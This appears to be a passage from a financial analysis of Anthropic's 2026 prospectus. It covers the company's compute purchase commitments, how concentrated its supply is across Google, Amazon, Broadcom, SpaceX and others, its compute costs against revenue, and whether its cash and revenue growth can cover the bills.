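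If SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, that spending was also concentrated in one supplier. Long-term contracts with many suppliers can take years to reduce a company's dependence on one of them, because most of the new capacity hasn't been built yet.

Google, by contrast, develops its Gemini models on its own TPUs and owns many of its data centres, so it needs to rent less from others. Its advertising profits also let it build capacity before it has a use for all of it. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and leaves most construction to companies that can borrow against their contracts with it.

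Owning data centres doesn't always give a company enough capacity. Meta has its own sites and still committed to pay CoreWeave about $35 billion. Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud companies, was CoreWeave's biggest customer and considered renting Nscale's campus before Anthropic did. These companies could have waited for their own buildings, so their decision to rent suggests the shortage affected much of the industry.

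Anthropic's rapid search for suppliers in 2026 was a common response to scarcity. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and it had underestimated its needs before. Running its main models on four families of chips is more unusual among its competitors, though Meta uses three. Anthropic had begun renting from both Amazon and Google by 2023, so the 2026 shortage can't explain why it started using more than one supplier.

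## October to December 2026: what the prospectus shows

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its prospectus. It amended the document on 2, 10 and 17 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The filings gave dollar values for most of the contracts Anthropic had signed in its rush for computing capacity, but reported totals still ranged from $542 billion to $900.9 billion.

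### Reconciling the totals

The October version of the prospectus left the total blank, so readers added up the parts themselves. By 30 June Anthropic had promised to buy at least $265.6 billion of services, up from $54.6 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. Its signed leases that had not yet started had grown from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion.

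These three figures total $832 billion, though Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, probably by adding the same figures.

On 2 November, Anthropic filled in the blank for its compute commitments with $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This appears to be the latest total as of early December.

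| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | The Information, before the filing | Deals signed over 11 months |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, 28 October | Probably commitments at the end of June plus those added later |
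| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases at 30 September, plus those signed since |
| $900.9 billion | Amended prospectus, 10 November | The same measure, updated |

Forlini's range starts from a $417 billion deal that Anthropic supposedly signed with various providers on 31 December 2025. That date must be wrong, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started totaled about $105 billion that day, a quarter of that amount, and it did not sign its large contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom until April 2026.

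The $417 billion is probably the sum of many agreements signed after 31 December 2025. Companies list important events that happen after year-end in a separate note to their yearly accounts. The amount is consistent with the first half of 2026, when purchase commitments and unstarted leases together grew by $482 billion.

Forlini then added the estimated cost of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic had left this estimate out of its table of commitments, and the amount depends on how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it. If the November total also leaves it out, Anthropic's planned spending is already above $1 trillion.

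About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less certain, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), because one side can end the contract or conditions have to be met before it starts. The SpaceX agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, probably make up much of this. The remaining $682 billion or so, about three-quarters of the total, is harder to get out of.

Anthropic's costs are spread over almost two decades. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion, about half the total, by the end of 2030.

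### How far the supply is really spread

Sean calculates that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion. The table shows each minimum as a share of the $895.4 billion total and lists the other large contracts. The dates and most of the remaining sums come from 每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese summary of the October filing.

| Supplier | Sum ($bn) | Period | Average per year ($bn) | Share of total |
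|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | 161.2 | Five-year leases | – | 18% |
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 | 14% |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | May 2026 to 2029 | 37 at full delivery | 13% |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 | 12% |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to May 2033 | 6.8 | 5% |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | To 2033 | 7.5 | 5% |
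| Lambda | 41.3 | To 2034 | – | 5% |
| Everyone else | About 252 | – | – | 28% |

The shares are approximate because they assume the total counts each contract at its full value. The last row is the total minus the other rows. It would include Akamai, AMD, TeraWulf and probably CoreWeave, which the prospectus does not name. The Lambda figure also fits the $86 billion that an earlier draft gave for Nscale and Lambda together, since $44.6 billion plus $41.3 billion is $85.9 billion.

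Anthropic must pay the three cloud minimums no matter how little it uses, and it can end the contracts only in limited cases, such as a serious breach by the supplier. Rijo reports that the minimum owed to Google rose by $6.8 billion between the October filing and the first amendment.

Anthropic's supply is more concentrated by type of chip than by company. No supplier accounts for more than 18% of the total, but Google's cloud contract and Broadcom's leases, which both depend largely on TPUs, together make up 32%. SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda supply Nvidia GPUs and account for another 28%, while Amazon's Trainium accounts for 12%. The split by chip is approximate because Google also rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic. If Anthropic goes ahead with the extra TPUs for 2028 to 2031, the TPU share would rise to about 40%, so a manufacturing problem with one generation of that chip could delay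 a large part of Anthropic's growth.

Supply is also much more concentrated over the next year, and the largest supplier, SpaceX, is the one that can leave most easily. SpaceX will charge $37 billion a year once it has delivered everything, more than the three cloud minimums combined, which average about $34 billion a year. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $31 billion from December 2026 to September 2027. That equals 44% of all the commitments due in the 12 months from October, though Anthropic may not count the full amount because either side can cancel during 2027.

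### What compute costs

In 2025 Anthropic spent $1.60 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. The ratio fell sharply in the first half of 2026 and then rose. The first-quarter figures in the table are the half-year results minus the second-quarter results.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result ($bn) |
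|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.3 | 70% | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% | −0.6 |

Downing found that less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent in the first half went to serving customers, or at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue. More than $5.9 billion went to research and development.

Anthropic earns far more from running Claude than it spends on the computing, so it could in principle become very profitable by doing less research, but in practice it has little room to do so. Mowshowitz attributes its slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers' disappointment with several of its models while OpenAI's were improving. He also reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development, which takes a great deal of compute.

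Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion in spending on compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges from its donation-matching programme. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic would have had to pay something for the $5.0 billion of computing under any contract, so only the extra cost of renting it at short notice counts as a penalty. Anthropic has not published the size of that premium, but 13% would be enough to explain the whole $567 million loss, since the same computing would then have cost $4.43 billion under long-term contracts. Anthropic described short-term compute as costing "significantly more", so the true premium is probably higher.

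### Why buying in a hurry costs more

Competition among sellers normally lowers prices. This advantage shrinks when a buyer needs more than the cheapest seller has ready. No one can build a data centre in a month, so a buyer in a hurry has to outbid other companies for existing capacity.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company needs 100 units of capacity immediately. One seller has 40 units free at $1 million each, another has 30 at $1.3 million, and a third has 30 at $1.8 million. The company pays $133 million in all. If it had ordered a year earlier, the cheapest seller could have built all 100 units for $100 million. If the sellers learn how badly the company needs the last 30 units, they may all ask for $1.8 million per unit, which would raise the bill to $180 million.

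Splitting an order has other disadvantages. Each contract is smaller, so the buyer gets a smaller volume discount, and its engineers have to connect, secure and test every new site. Young suppliers also pay higher interest rates than Amazon or Google, and they need to recover that interest from their customers.

SpaceX's contracts show how much GPU rents varied in 2026. In June Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. robonomics, in *SpaceX*, calculates that this is about $11.50 per GPU per hour, at the high end of what companies paid for GPUs without a long contract. Anthropic's May contract cost about $5.30 per GPU per hour if it covered the 325,000 GPUs that SpaceX later reported. Some of the difference probably reflects newer chips in Google's contract. But Anthropic may also have got a fairly good price for capacity at short notice, even though it paid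 much more than under its long contracts. Google's contract also shows that it was short of computing too, although it designs its own chips and owns many data centres.

### Suppliers with several roles

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first, and that what they learn about its business "could inform their competitive strategies", as Forlini reports.

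A minimum commitment makes the first danger worse. If Google gave its own Gemini models priority for new TPUs, Anthropic would not have to pay for chips it had not received. But that money would still be committed to Google, and Anthropic would need more to rent replacements elsewhere, probably at short notice. Its contracts presumably set delivery dates and penalties, but the published accounts of the filing do not describe them.

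The investments also carry conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of its promised funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's account of the exhibits, the contracts that Anthropic filed with the prospectus. If sales fell short, Anthropic could lose that money when it needed help with its bills, and it would still owe Google the same minimum payment. Amazon's stake in Anthropic cannot exceed 12%, which limits Amazon's influence but not what it can learn as a supplier.

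Anthropic's customers are a separate risk because, as Kahn stresses, they can leave while its cloud bills stay fixed. Net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. Customers who expand that quickly clearly find Claude useful, but few of them can have built it into their long-term budgets yet, and those who pay by usage can cut back just as quickly.

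### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's programme for reducing its dependence on the big cloud companies. A cloud company ordinarily provides the building, power, chips and software in one package. Under Direct, partners find the site and electricity, set up the data centre and run it for Anthropic, which leases the chips separately. The prospectus lists Fluidstack as one of these partners, and the first Direct data centre began operating in 2026.

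As with the TeraWulf lease, the aim is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic also expects "long-term economic advantages", presumably because it no longer pays a cloud company's profit margin. Direct compute should make up a growing share of its total.

Forlini reports that Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years under this programme, excluding interest. 每经网 gives $161.2 billion for five-year leases of TPU equipment from Broadcom, also excluding interest. The two figures probably cover the same or overlapping leases. Neither account explains the $36 billion difference, but it is close to the roughly $35 billion that a separate company borrowed to buy TPUs for Anthropic, so perhaps only one of the figures includes that arrangement.

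Forlini also writes that Anthropic began making commitments for Direct around 30 September 2026. Like the date of the $417 billion deal, this looks like the date of a set of accounts rather than the date the commitments began. Anthropic had announced its plan with Fluidstack in November 2025, and a data centre already in operation must have had contracts before the end of September.

If most of the leased equipment is TPUs, Direct only partly reduces Anthropic's dependence on Google. Google no longer runs the data centre and learns less about how Anthropic uses it, but it still designs the chip and can decide what the next generation does well.

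Direct also moves risks to Anthropic that a cloud company would normally carry. Under some of its 20-year agreements for power and data centres, Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If the yearly increases were 3%, the payment in the twentieth year would be 75% higher than in the first. Some sites will burn natural gas to generate their own electricity, and Anthropic has agreed to cover the fuel costs without limit. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's contract to buy power, and promised to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

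A developer can borrow against terms like these because its lenders know that someone will pay for the plant whatever happens to gas prices. Anthropic takes the risk that it will no longer need the site in the 2040s.

### Broadcom's financing

Broadcom will accept notes for $42 billion of the chip rent, about a quarter of the $161.2 billion, so Anthropic still has to pay most of the rent in cash. If Anthropic issued all the notes at once and repaid nothing for five years, the 9% interest would raise the debt to about $66 billion.

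Forlini ranks Broadcom first among Anthropic's infrastructure partners by potential financing, ahead of Google ($20 billion) and Amazon ($15 billion). If the notes are separate from Broadcom's $29 billion guarantee for the company that leases TPUs to Anthropic, Broadcom could lose up to $71 billion across both. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Broadcom was backing a $63 billion chip deal by November. That figure may include the $29 billion guarantee.

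Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's loan creates potential conflicts of interest, as reported in Dina (2026), *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*. A lender usually wants its borrower to spend carefully, while a chip seller wants its customer to buy more. A large debt to Broadcom could also make it harder for Anthropic to move its next order to Nvidia or Amazon, even if their chips were better. But Broadcom would lose a great deal if Anthropic failed, so it has good reason to be flexible about payment in a bad year.

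### Can Anthropic afford it?

Anthropic has an unusual amount of cash for a young company. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was a positive $3.9 billion. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, mostly because an accounting rule made it revalue notes convertible into shares as its share price rose. The revaluation used no cash.

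The share sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, Inquisitr reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Almost all of the money went to Anthropic, since existing shareholders planned to sell only about 3% of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026). Its cash should therefore have reached roughly $210 billion, about three times what it owes under its commitments in the first 12 months.

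Revenue growth would make the bills easier to pay. To cover the $70.7 billion and keep compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic needs about $122 billion of revenue in those 12 months, which it would reach by growing 25% a quarter. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second.

Anthropic's existing commitments are larger in later years, averaging about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. The table compares this average with several levels of revenue.

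| Yearly revenue in that period | Compared with the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | Share taken by existing commitments |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | Unchanged | 173% |
| $136 billion | Double | 86% |
| $203 billion | Triple | 58% |
| $339 billion | Five times | 35% |

Anthropic therefore needs revenue of about $200 billion a year just to keep compute at the share of revenue that produced an operating loss in the third quarter. In December 2025 Amodei used the same figure, for 2027 or 2028, as an example of how an AI company might overextend itself. Anthropic has a little longer than that to reach it, and its revenue by late 2026 was far higher than he could have counted on.

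Its cash would also give it time if growth stopped. Apart from compute and the donation charges, Anthropic's costs are about $23 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace and Anthropic paid every commitment on schedule, $210 billion would last until about spring 2030. If revenue fell by half, the money would run out in early 2029. These rough estimates leave out price cuts and any new compute or borrowing. They also assume that Anthropic keeps every contract, although it could probably drop SpaceX's and some of the other conditional ones.

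Anthropic pays the three big cloud providers, as well as Nscale and Lambda, only on delivery, which protects it well if they are late. This does not protect it against weak demand, because the suppliers would then deliver on time and Anthropic would have to pay. Capacity might even arrive faster in a slump, since other customers would give up their places in the queue.

Anthropic could also raise more money by selling shares. At the sale price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. Selling another 5% at that price would raise about $75 billion, more than Anthropic owes in the first year. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the sale price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors who had seen the $900.9 billion figure evidently thought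 Anthropic could pay. But if sales of Claude stalled, Anthropic would need the money more, and investors would pay much less for new shares.
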